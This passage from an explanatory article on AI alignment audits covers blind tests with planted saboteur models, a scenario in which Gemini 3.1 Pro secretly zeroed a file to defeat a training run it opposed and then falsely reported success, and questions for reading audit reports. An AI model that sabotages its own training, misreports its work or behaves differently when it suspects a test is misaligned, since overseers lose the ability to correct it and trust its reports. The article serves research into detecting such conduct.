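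The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a determined saboteur would be. The researchers hadn't trained them to hide from an audit, and they sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would prove sabotage. An auditor would have to notice that the model did certain tasks slightly worse than it could.

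The audit found clear examples of sabotage from both of the subtler saboteurs, although they committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time in a separate evaluation on ordinary coding work. This is some evidence that the audit could find uncommon behaviour.

### How people review the findings

The blind test followed Anthropic's process for reviewing real audits, in which a person reads the agent's scores and report, opens the most suspicious transcripts and looks for more evidence of the same behaviour. In the benign models, Bowman found some worrying signs, including a false report from a model acting as a monitor, but couldn't find further clear examples of sabotage. In a real audit, he would have followed up on these signs.

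Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for publishing individual findings in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They wrote scenarios, ran them with Petri, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios to look for more serious failures. They then ran each final scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to sort the outcomes, so they could estimate how often each one occurred.

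In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to a planned training run. It replaced a file with zeros so that the run would have no effect, then reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and none of the other ten models did in 200 runs.

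Judge errors probably don't explain Gemini's result. The judge never mistook innocent behaviour for secret sabotage in those 200 runs, which puts its false-positive rate there below about 1.5%. Something particular to Gemini's transcripts could still have misled the judge, but readers can check this because the researchers published all 240 transcripts.

It is much less certain how often Gemini would do this elsewhere. Even for this scenario, twenty runs give an interval of about 34% to 74%, and Lynch and colleagues note that their error bars don't account for the judge's mistakes. They also developed the scenario while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a model with a low rate might have failed in a scenario developed while testing that model. They advise against using the rates to rank models.

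Gemini also said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more likely, but they show that a model can behave badly while it suspects a test. The researchers took their main example from a run in which Gemini didn't mention a test.

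### Questions for an audit report

A reader can learn a lot about an audit by asking the following:

1. **Where did the scenarios come from?** If the testers revised them until this target failed, the failures may be real, but the failure rate measures how well the revisions worked.
2. **Which versions and settings did the testers use?** The answer should cover all three models, the turn limit, the realism filter and the release of Petri. Meridian Labs changed how the judge handles branches in version 3.0.9, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.
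3. **How many separate scenarios are behind the result?** Several judges' scores of one conversation, or several conversations from one seed, are worth less than the same number of unrelated tests.
4. **How did the testers combine the scores?** The worst moment, the worst branch and the worst of several runs all raise the score, while an average over thousands of transcripts can hide a rare but serious failure.
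5. **How often does the judge flag harmless conversations?** The controls should be as long as the real audits. Petri can also rescore saved transcripts with a different judge, which is a cheap way to see whether a finding depends on the first one.
6. **What happened to the bad audits?** The report should say how many had incoherent scenarios, how many targets mentioned a test and how many never noticed the opportunity to misbehave. It should also say whether these audits counted towards the scores.
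7. **Who read the transcripts, and how did they choose them?** "We reviewed the findings manually" could mean ten transcripts or a thousand. The number of flagged transcripts that the readers rejected is especially useful, because it gives a rough idea of the judge's precision.
8. **Would the audit have found the failure if it existed?** A clean result means more if the same procedure has recently found similar faults that someone planted in a similar model.
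9. **Did anyone use the audit to train or choose the model?** Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri scores as the goal. The best score from such a search will be too good on average, and the model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. A fair test would need new scenarios and a judge that played no part in the training.
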